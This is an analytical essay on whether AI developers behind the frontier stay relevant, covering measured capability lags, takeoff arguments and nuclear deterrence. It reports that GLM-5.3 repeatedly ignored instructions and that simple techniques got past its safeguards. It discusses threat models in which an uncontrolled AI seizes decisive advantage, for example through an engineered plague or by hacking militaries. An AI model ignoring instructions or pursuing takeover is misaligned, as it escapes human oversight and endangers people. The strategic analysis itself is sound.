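# Whether AI developers behind the frontier still matter once the leader reaches transformative capability

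## What a lagging developer is, and how far behind followers are in 2026

Suppose an AI company finishes automating its own research in January. Its systems now choose the experiments, write the code and train the next model, while people supervise. A second company is on course to do the same the following January. People who study AI strategy disagree about whether the second company will still be an independent actor by then. Some expect the first company to be too far ahead to catch. Others think a company with chips, customers and a government behind it will remain powerful even if its software is second-best. And some worry mainly that the second company will build something dangerous and lose control of it, regardless of which company is ahead.

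The first company in this example is the leader and the second is a follower. The follower's *lag* is the calendar time it needs to reach the leader's current capability, which here is twelve months. The *capability gap* is how much more the leader's systems can do than the follower's at a given moment. A twelve-month lag can accompany a small gap or an enormous one, depending on how fast the leader improves during those months.

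*Transformative capability* means AI able to change the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Many writers say it begins with automated research, so the example starts there. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI's research ability goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and nobody knows how long it will last.

Each developer's models also form a *lineage*. Every generation draws on the last, and the line has its own training, its own flaws and its own owner. Claude, from the American company Anthropic, is one lineage, and Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is another. If Anthropic finds and repairs a dangerous tendency in Claude, Kimi keeps whatever tendencies it has. (The separation is not perfect, since a follower can train its model on a stronger model's answers, which is distillation.)

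### Rival, trading partner, hazard

"Still matters" can mean several things, and much of the disagreement comes from mixing them up.

A follower may matter as a rival for power, but only if it has enough economic, scientific or military capability to block or overtake the leader. Whether it does depends almost entirely on the size of the capability gap.

A lagging developer may matter because it has something to trade or withhold that doesn't require the best model, such as chips, electricity, data, a market, or its consent to an agreement. Customers are the easiest to count. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek overtook Google in August 2026 in weekly requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models. Google had been first for 51 weeks. The ranking covers only one service, and it suggests a stronger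 bargaining position than DeepSeek has. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run them, so it can withhold only models it hasn't yet released.

A follower may also matter as a source of uncontrolled systems, which are AIs that pursue goals their developer did not intend and that the developer cannot stop. The follower's importance then depends, at least at first, on how much damage such a system could do against existing defences, rather than on how the follower compares with the leader.

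A developer can therefore have no hope of catching the leader and still be a serious hazard. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in 2026, is a modest current example. Although it trails the leading models, it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage cyberattack scenarios at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work at Anthropic,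 a competitor of Z.ai, so it is useful to have Irregular's results from outside the company.

In a controlled test by the research group Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, and the model worked backwards from such fixes to the flaws.

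Most of this is evidence of misuse, in which people use a capable model against a target. There is much less evidence of models escaping their developers' control, and for GLM-5.3 it consists of the ignored instructions. In both cases, once open weights have been copied to private machines, the developer can't monitor the copies or switch them off.

### How testers measure a lag

The basic way to measure a follower's lag is to count the days since a public model from the leader first matched or beat the follower's current best score.

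Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models lag in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. On December 3, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the public models with a score of 368. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

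Kimi's 93-day lag depends partly on when it was measured. Moonshot had released the weights on November 4, when the lag was 64 days, and the other 29 days passed after that. By this method, a lag grows by one day every day until the follower releases something better, and then it drops. Lags on the day of release are easier to compare. They were 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo, which vary too much to support a trend line.

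Epoch AI deals with the calendar problem by averaging the lag over every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best model in existence was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it resampled the benchmark results many times and refitted its index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, each time. An open model counted as having plausibly caught up with an older leading model if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. The average lag was four months. Under a stricter rule, which required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the average was six months.

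From the same data, Epoch put the average capability gap at 8 index points, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla instead measured the length of task a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. It fitted data from the evaluation group METR and found that open models lagged by about 4.4 months, a gap at which closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models could.

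Followers seem to be somewhat further behind on cyberattack skills, which governments watch most closely. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the closed models had six to seven months earlier. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an earlier generation that summer. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

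AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each, and on simulated computer networks that the models had to break into unaided. The best-known network is a corporate one called "The Last Ones", where a full attack involves 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI trusts the short tasks more because it has few simulated networks, and because a model that stalls in one may lack either hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long task. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so they may lag slightly less than its figures suggest.

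It is harder to say whether followers are gaining. The lag AISI measured shrank over the year, while Epoch's general measure lengthened slightly from its average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Barry's later figure for cyber is at the top of AISI's range, possibly because two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made unusually large jumps in April. AISI had warned that its result did not show whether open models would match those jumps.

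*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that would fit this mixed picture. It divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and compares models only on the benchmarks of their own era. At the start of each era, one laboratory jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and narrow the gap. In each new era, open models have taken about half as long as in the previous one to match the first closed model.

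On this account, the size of a lag depends a lot on when it is measured. Followers are furthest behind at the start of an era, so a figure from late in an era makes them look closer to the leader. Automated AI research would presumably begin a new era. If so, the three-month lag of December 2026 is a poor forecast of how far behind followers will be once AI research is automated, even though the lag has halved.

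### One model, several lags

How far a model lags depends on the test used to measure it. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, showed this in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about level with models two months old. CAISI committed in advance to its own set of nine benchmarks, which covered five fields and included two benchmarks that were not public. On that set, V4 Pro was about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. In July, CAISI (2026) published similar tests of GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. AISI had also tested both models.

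| Follower's model | Test | Public model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own choice, in CAISI's comparison | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five fields | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, "The Last Ones" | none; fell short of Sonnet 4.5 | over 7 months |
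| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all fields | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber only | Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, "The Last Ones" | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

The individual scores suggest that the difference comes from whether the benchmarks are public or private. On competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5, then the strongest model in the comparison, scored 100%. On a private CAISI test of translating software between programming languages, they scored 44% and 78%. Epoch also notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers train harder for the public ones. If that is right, public benchmarks understate the lag.

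CAISI's method of combining the tests also measures the capability gap. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The logarithm of the odds of success is then θ − δ. When one model's log-odds are subtracted from another's, δ cancels, so a given difference in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI rescales θ so that 200 points mean about three times the odds. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so the eight-month gap between them corresponds to GPT-5.5 having more than ten times the odds of success on any given task.

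Kimi K3 is an even clearer case. When Moonshot launched it in July 2026, it beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models in tests of front-end coding, which builds the part of a website that users see. Axios ran the news under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Six days later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reported that K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average on "The Last Ones", while the strongest American models reached 28.5. The testers also gave K3 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages inside the Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so on 20 of the 41 on average.

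By Raschka's general index, K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. A short average lag can hide a wide gap in a skill that matters to someone. But a model that is behind can still be dangerous. In one attempt out of ten, K3 completed all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders or alarms, so a well-run company would be a harder target.

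### The models that outsiders cannot test

All of these lags are between public models, but the leaders have better unreleased ones. Raschka acknowledges that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and Epoch cites unreleased models as a second reason to think its figure is too low.

In August, Anthropic disclosed that its staff were heavily using a model it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The model was a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks, though a smaller step than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. By November, the gap between internal and public models seems to have grown. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who described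 unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than the public ones and hard to contain in internal tests. The sources are anonymous and nobody has published scores, but some of the output is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

If P is the public lag, L is how long the leader kept the matching model in-house before releasing it, and F is how long the follower kept its own, then the follower reached that capability P + L − F after the leader did. Kimi K3.1 Pro's public lag at release was roughly two months, but L and F are unknown. If Moonshot released it at once, Anthropic would have had to hold Fable 5.1 back for ten months to make the real lag a year. That seems long for a period when Anthropic was releasing a new top model every few months. A hidden lead of a few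 months is more plausible and would put the real lag nearer to half a year.

This calculation works only for models that the leader eventually releases. Mills describes a debate inside both companies about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. If they did that, the public frontier would stop advancing, followers would catch up with it within months, and the measured lag would fall to zero while the real lag grew. Followers would also be unable to copy the newest models, which might slow their progress.

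### Who is twelve months behind

None of these testers places a leading developer a year behind. Followers with closed models are closest to the frontier. In late October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on Epoch's index (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). That was level with Claude Fable 5.1, then less than two months old, and behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 raised the record to 174 in November. Meta's Muse Spark, also closed, scored 155.1 on its release in April, just below the 155.3 of Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The leading Chinese developers are two to eight months behind, depending on the test, and Amazon's open-weight line is about six months behind.

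A twelve-month lag is at the upper end of estimates. Until Kimi K3 appeared, American companies and officials took comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, and AISI's range for how far open models lagged on cyber in 2025 went up to ten months. A follower a full year behind, like the one in the example, is therefore either a second-rank company today or one of the present followers if it runs short of chips, the leader makes a jump that takes unusually long to copy, or the leader has a hidden lead much longer than the evidence suggests.

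Only models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card have a measured lag close to a year. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that these models match the best models in the world within a year or less. If that held through takeoff, by the January when the follower automated its research, a model as capable as the leader's from a year earlier might already run on a home computer, where no developer could stop it.

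## The view that a developer a year behind becomes irrelevant

The best-known argument that followers drop out compares how long a takeoff lasts with how far apart rival projects usually are. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made it in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Katja Grace (2014) summarised the chapter for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 7*. If the takeoff is over in days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second one starts. If it takes decades, several projects will go through it together, and none will be far enough ahead to overpower the rest. For a takeoff of months or a few years, Bostrom thought either outcome was possible.

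To estimate the usual lag, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build. The second country was 49 months behind with the fission bomb, 36 with the hydrogen bomb, and 60 with missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads. With satellites, human spaceflight and intercontinental missiles, it was one to four months behind. A twelve-month lag would not be unusual compared with these cases.

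The first project stands to gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, Bostrom's term for a lead in technology and other resources "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A country that would win most wars does not meet this standard, and many people who want their own country to win an AI race claim only a weaker advantage. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* contrasts Bostrom's term with the "robust military superiority" that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written about. A follower facing robust military superiority would lose a war, but it might still be able to do enough damage to deter the leader from starting one.

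Bostrom's argument does not depend on a takeoff of days. In one of his examples, it takes a year to go from human-level AI to *strong superintelligence*, an intellect far beyond that of present-day humanity combined. The leader starts six months ahead. After nine months it reaches the *crossover*, when the system's own work begins to drive most of its improvement, and it reaches strong superintelligence three months later. The table gives Bostrom's timetable and adds a follower twelve months behind.

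| Milestone | Leader | Follower six months behind | Follower twelve months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | month 0 | month 6 | month 12 |
| Crossover | month 9 | month 15 | month 21 |
| Strong superintelligence | month 12 | month 18 | month 24 |

When the leader finishes, the nearer follower is still three months short of the crossover, and the other has only just reached human level. Both are as many months behind as before, but the gap in capability has grown because most of the progress came at the end. For a time, nobody else has anything comparable to the leader's system, and Bostrom thought the leader could use that time to disable its rivals permanently. A superintelligent system would be extremely good at strategy, persuasion, hacking, technological research and making money, as well as at improving itself.

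Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave the main objection in a guest section of Grace's post. He argued that new technologies usually spread, through sale or imitation, before a small group can use them to dominate anyone. To outcompete the rest of the world, a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive, which Christiano thought possible but unlikely. By the same arithmetic, a developer that spent $100 billion a year would need only a hundredfold increase.

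### How a gradual takeoff could have the same result

Christiano expected the arrival of advanced AI to be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with many countries and companies advancing together. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) accepted that premise in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* and argued that one project might still become able to take over the world.

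Kokotajlo starts from military history, claiming that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. He expresses this in Elo ratings, the chess scale on which a 400-point lead means winning about 90% of the time. He guesses that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the whole world of 1910. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. In a dogfight between aircraft built 30 years apart, the newer ones would win until they ran out of ammunition.

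Kokotajlo then converts the 30 years. If progress runs *s* times as fast as it did in the industrial era, a lag of *t* years is worth *s* × *t* industrial-era years. A 30-year lead would then take three years to build up at 10 times the speed, and under four months at 100 times. He put the chance that a single project gets the ability to dominate at 30% or more. (Kokotajlo later retracted part of the reasoning, which relied on the leader hoarding its ideas, but the historical analogy can be judged separately.)

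For a follower twelve months behind, the same formula gives a lag of 10 years at the low end of Christiano's range and 100 at the high end. The lag reaches 30 years only if progress is at least 30 times as fast as normal, which is a strong assumption. Even Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which expects very rapid change, argues for only about 10 times the normal speed, or a century of technological progress in a decade.

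Kokotajlo's own illustration has a similar problem. In it, the leader starts a year ahead, and leaks and spying cut the lead to six months, which he says is worth 15 to 150 years of progress. At the speedup he set out to accept, 10 to 100 times, six months is worth only 5 to 50 years. His figures require a speedup of 30 to 300 times, which is a stronger assumption, though it could hold if AI keeps accelerating research.

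He also considers whether the followers could pool their research and shut the leader out. He replies that AI progress depends on a few gifted people talking face to face, which is hard to organise across a coalition, and that a coalition which managed it would be the new leading project. The second point is a partial concession, because if a coalition can take the lead, a lagging developer matters as a possible member.

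### Testing the military analogy

The example of Germany is weaker than it looks, because armies depend on the trade and supplies of their own time. The German army of 1939 needed more fuel, steel and munitions than the Europe of 1910 produced, and its reserves were too small to finish a conquest without them. Until 1941, Germany also imported goods from the Soviet Union that tsarist Russia could not have supplied. In 1910, the army might have won every battle until it ran out of fuel. A defender of the analogy could answer that Germany would have captured western Europe first and adapted the industry there within a year or two. The question can't be settled, but the supply problem makes the claim that Germany "could have conquered the world" much less certain.

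An AI leader would not be travelling through time, so it could use the power stations and chip factories around it. But unlike Germany in 1939, whose factories had already built its army, a developer 30 years ahead in research would have 30 years' worth of designs but much the same factories as everyone else.

The naval examples also cast doubt on this view, because a new design gave a lasting advantage only over countries that lacked the shipyards to copy it. The British battleship *Dreadnought*, launched in 1906, made older battleships obsolete, including Britain's own, but Germany launched its first equivalent two years later.

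Even a large lead in weapons may not give a country control. When the United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001, many of the weapons used against it were left over from the Soviet war of the 1980s. The Taliban government fell within months, but the Taliban were back in power twenty years later.

The favourite example on the other side is the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire. Cortés began with about 500 Spaniards against an empire of several million. Readers of Grace's summary objected that the Spanish owed much of their success to disease and large numbers of local allies. Kokotajlo replied in the same discussion that an AI could find allies too, and that a takeover might look like a war between human factions, with an AI advising one of them and somehow in charge at the end. This is a reasonable answer, but it changes the argument, because the advantage now comes from political skill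 and depends little on the 30-year lead in weapons.

### Months of lead between states

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to the United States and China in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He is also an AI investor (Axios, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, 2024), so he has a financial interest in the field.

In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner's main example of a decisive technological lead is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligent researchers to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade,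 so that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's.

This is close to Kokotajlo's calculation at about 10 times the normal speed and has the same consequence. A lead of two or three years would match the gap in the Gulf War, while a one-year lead would be worth about a decade. The coalition also aimed only to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and its government survived the war.

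Aschenbrenner said that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, but he called this plausible rather than certain, and he had a different mechanism in mind. In a rapid takeoff, a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. The first superhuman systems might then be decisive even before they were widely used, if they could hack into an opponent's military and shut it down. He also mentioned small drone swarms that threaten every enemy leader, and new biological weapons.

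He expected nuclear deterrents to fail as well. Better sensors would find submarines, millions of tiny drones would sabotage launchers, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile. But the leader would need time to manufacture the drones and interceptors, and a lead of months probably wouldn't be enough. The attack would also have to be nearly perfect, since a few surviving warheads could destroy several of the leader's cities.

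These were forecasts, and the military ones are still untested. Aschenbrenner thought AI might automate its own research in 2027 or 2028 and reach superintelligence by the end of the decade. Edison (2026), in *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, graded eight of his predictions. Three were on track, one was wrong, and the other four were open or too early to grade. Another review, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found him more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Neither review offers much evidence on whether a lead wins wars. But the prediction graded wrong is relevant here, because Aschenbrenner expected open-weight models to fade and they have stayed within months of the leaders.

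Others have since repeated the core claim. In *The AI danger that matters most?* (Thiessen, 2026), Chris Brose, the president of the defence company Anduril, says a country that falls behind in AI may never catch up, because better AI builds better AI. Anduril sells AI weapons to the American government, so Brose has a commercial interest in the argument. The argument also doesn't show that a follower becomes irrelevant. In Bostrom's timetable the follower never catches up, yet it has its own superintelligence a year after the leader. Whether the follower still matters depends on whether the leader can do something irreversible during that year.

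Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, makes the same objection to Amodei. He asks how a small advantage in models leads to military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances seem to stop mattering. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, the research organisation RAND advises the United States to keep its options open because nobody knows how the next phase will go.

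### Having the advantage and using it

Bostrom and Kokotajlo distinguish being able to dominate from choosing to. For example, the United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann wanted it to threaten or launch a first strike while it had the monopoly. Instead, in 1946, the American government proposed putting nuclear technology under an international agency, and Stalin refused.

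It is not clear that a strike would have worked. In the discussion of Grace's summary, one reader thought the early bombs could have given the United States control of the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory and industry in 1941 and 1942, and might have responded to the loss of a few cities by overrunning the rest of Europe. If people still disagree about this decades later, an AI leader could easily have a decisive advantage and not use it because it was unsure.

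Bostrom also argues that human leaders hold back because they dislike gambling everything they have, because they follow moral rules, and because members of a conspiracy worry that a smaller group will push them out next. An AI acting for itself might have none of these restraints, so the argument that someone will use the advantage is stronger for an uncontrolled system than for the company that built it. Kokotajlo, too, worried mainly about uncontrolled systems. He thought a company with an obedient AI might refuse to take over the world and instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised projects. Such a ban would take away a follower's independence without anyone conquering it.

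A leader with scruples also needs more capability. Kaj Sotala (2016) observes in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff* that an AI with no concern for people could use an engineered plague, provided it could keep its own electricity running afterwards. An AI that cared about the people now alive would have to find a less destructive method, which would probably take more skill. The same should hold for human leaders, so a scrupulous developer may need a larger lead than a ruthless one.

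The follower can also act, and it has the most reason to do so before the leader's advantage is complete. A nuclear-armed follower is highly relevant during that period. Aschenbrenner expected "tremendous" incentives for first strikes, since each side would want to disable the other's computing clusters before falling permanently behind. *The Leopold Model*, a response to his essays, warns that this could become all-out war before anyone gains a decisive advantage.

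### What the view needs to be true

Both versions of the argument depend on a fast takeoff, but they differ in what has to advance quickly. Bostrom's requires AI to go from human level to superintelligence in about a year or less. Kokotajlo's requires technology in general, including weapons, to advance at least 30 times as fast as it did in the industrial era. Rapid progress confined to AI research would meet Bostrom's condition but not Kokotajlo's.

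The leader also has to keep its lead through the takeoff. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, argues that the theft of an automated researcher would wipe out the leader's advantage at the worst possible moment. Aschenbrenner raised the same fear in 2024, predicting that American labs would leak their key breakthroughs to China within two years unless security improved. He therefore thought the United States would have to act to make the follower irrelevant, and that it was on course to fail.

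Finally, the leader has to turn its research ability into physical power, and twelve months looks like a short time to do that. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner argues that robotics is mainly a software problem, which automated researchers would solve, and that robots would then build factories that make more robots. But he accepts that robots might delay this by a few years. If the follower goes through its takeoff at the same pace as the leader, it reaches superintelligence twelve months later, however fast that pace is. A faster takeoff increases the leader's advantage during those months but doesn't give it more time to build.

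A leader with a twelve-month lead would therefore have to slow the follower down, keep pulling ahead after the first year, or win mostly with software. Sotala thinks winning mostly with software might not take a huge lead. If attack is easier than defence, a small edge in one crucial skill could be enough. But then a follower that acquires the same skill a year later could also do enormous damage, unless the leader has already stopped it or built a defence.

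## The view that followers remain independent powers

A leader can stop a follower only if it is well ahead, and the economist Robin Hanson thinks new technology rarely gives anyone that large a lead. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argues that intelligence probably improves the way organisms and industrial economies do, through many small changes. If so, no single discovery is worth much, and a developer that misses one still has nearly all the others.

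In *What are reasonable AI fears*, Hanson (2023) lists what it would take for one project to leave everyone else behind. The technology would have to advance in one big lump, improve many kinds of ability, and stay secret inside the project for a long time. Each is rare, and the combination is rarer. Hanson puts the chance of the full scenario, in which the AI's goals also change radically as it grows, at much less than 1%. That looks too low for the part in which one project leaves the others behind. Current AI already improves many kinds of ability, and if the jump were big enough, it wouldn't have to stay secret for long.

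*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Paul Christiano took over the gradualist side of this debate with his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano argues that developers try to make AI as useful as they can, so before anyone has incredibly capable AI, others should have AI that is slightly worse and almost as valuable. The leader would therefore always face rivals with comparable AI. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* reconstructs the next step of the argument, which is that the runners-up can fight back fairly well with what they have and soon reach the level the leader was at, although by then the leader has moved on.

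Issawiki also raises the problem that progress might be smooth until AI is just short of human generality and then jump. "Slightly worse" describes a follower one month behind much better than one twelve months behind, unless the takeoff is slow.

### Why a government could do what a company couldn't

Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* includes a simple model of how a leader might pull away even without a jump. Each project makes discoveries at its own rate and either publishes or hoards them. Every project can use the published discoveries plus its own secret ones. The project with the biggest hoard therefore has the most to work with, even if the others together discover far more, and its lead keeps growing.

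Christiano objected that companies usually sell access to what they discover and use the money to discover more. A leader that refuses to sell has less to spend than its competitors and falls behind in chips and everything else. On this view, the followers don't need to conspire against the leader, because the world economy already works as a coalition that the leader has opted out of.

Kokotajlo replied that AI companies can live on investors' money for years, as DeepMind was then doing with losses of about a billion dollars a year. In an economy growing 10 or 100 times as fast as usual, those investors would soon be poor compared with the companies that had been selling. But that would take a few years, and a leader twelve months ahead probably needs to hoard its AI for only one year. It could also sell its AI's services while keeping the methods secret, as Google does with its search engine.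 The trade argument is therefore weak if takeoff is short and fast.

A deliberate alliance of followers has its own difficulties. The second to tenth strongest countries could often have combined against the strongest, but they usually haven't. A large alliance also has more people who might leak secrets to its rival than the leader does. Kokotajlo expected the projects to end up in two or three blocs of almost equal strength. That would favor followers, because a bloc with rivals of nearly equal strength needs its members.

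Christiano's doubts were about companies and small projects. He agreed that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up. A project with more computing power than everyone else combined would already account for a large share of the world's spending, and he thought it would be better described as a coalition of states.

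Kokotajlo suggested that a government could tax a booming AI economy and put the money into a secret project. The project's budget would grow with the economy, so the rest of the economy couldn't outgrow it. Continuity would therefore give a follower some protection against a rival company but much less against a rival state. Against a state, a follower needs some form of strength that doesn't depend on keeping up.

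### What nuclear weapons protect

China and the United States have the leading AI developers, and both have nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that these weapons matter more than who wins the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The winner will not rule the world if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact.

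Deterrence depends on a *second-strike capability*, which is a country's ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still answer with a devastating one. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in November 2025, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explained how this capability protects a weaker country. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and American conventional forces are far superior, but the United States still can't dictate to Russia on anything the Russian government cares about enough to risk escalation.

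This protection is limited because, as Goldstein and Salib point out, a government can credibly threaten nuclear war over its own territory or survival but not over most other things. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. If China won the AI race, the United States could still defend its own territory, but it probably couldn't threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. A leader might also fight many more proxy wars and win them. A nuclear-armed follower in that position would still be independent but no longer a global power.

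To remove even this protection, the leader would have to destroy all the follower's weapons at once, cut communications between the follower's commanders and their weapons, or shoot down whatever the follower launched.

### Why 95% may not be enough

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, so searchers mostly have to listen for them in an enormous, noisy ocean. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. An AI could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors and underwater drones, but Winter-Levy expects the defender to respond with jamming, decoys and recordings of submarine noise. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so the attacker has to find every one.

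AI makes missile launchers that move by road easier to find, because it is good at picking out patterns in satellite images that analysts don't have time to look at. But a country doesn't need the best AI for simple countermeasures such as hanging netting over its roads, building dummy launchers or driving the real ones faster.

If a follower has 100 launchers and submarines, and the leader has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the leader will destroy all of them only 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). To have a 95% chance of destroying them all, it would need a 99.95% chance against each. In practice the errors would probably be linked, since a decoy that works once is likely to work everywhere. That makes complete success somewhat more likely than if the chances were independent, but a failure could leave many weapons intact.

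Whether a 95% chance is good enough depends on what the leader stands to gain and lose. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula. If π is the probability that the strike works, V the value of winning, D the damage from retaliation and I the cost of the attempt, the attacker breaks even when

πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, or V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

At 95%, and ignoring I, the strike is worthwhile if winning is worth more than one nineteenth of the damage from retaliation. People who say "95% is not enough" therefore have to believe that governments care far more about keeping their own cities than about dominating another country. This is probably true of most governments, but a ruthless one, or an uncontrolled AI with no cities to lose, might decide differently. The formula also gives waiting a value of zero. A leader that is already safe and prosperous has something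 to lose by striking, so its threshold for striking should be higher.

The leader would also have trouble knowing that its chance of success was 95%. It can practise against its own submarines and run simulations, but it can't rehearse the strike, or the cyberattack on the follower's command network, against the real target. Lalwani asks what an American president would do if told that an AI had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The president would have to believe the claim and then launch hundreds or thousands of warheads based on it.

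*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* takes the opposite view. It claims that an AGI race has no equivalent of a nuclear second strike, because the first country to get an obedient AGI dominates its rival in every domain. But this assumes that the leader could neutralize the rival's nuclear deterrent, which is the point in dispute. If the rival's missile submarines survive, the leader does not dominate it in the domain that matters most.

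### A gap large enough to change this

Winter-Levy accepts that a fast takeoff could open "windows of vulnerability", in which AI improves faster than threatened countries can adapt. Countries adapt their nuclear forces slowly. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), the United States formally began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and plans to finish it in 2031, and the class is due to serve until late in the century. If AI made research on undersea sensors ten times as fast, a decade would bring a century's worth of progress, more than would otherwise occur during any submarine's time in service.

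By the same arithmetic, a leader twelve months ahead would have about ten years' worth of new sensor designs. But it would still have to build the sensors and spread them across the oceans, and others would see it doing so. Others would not see an AI getting much better at interpreting data the leader already collects, and Winter-Levy thinks this could give the leader a larger window of opportunity. Hacking the command network also requires no factories. Because both are mostly software, they are the most likely ways for a twelve-month lead to matter.

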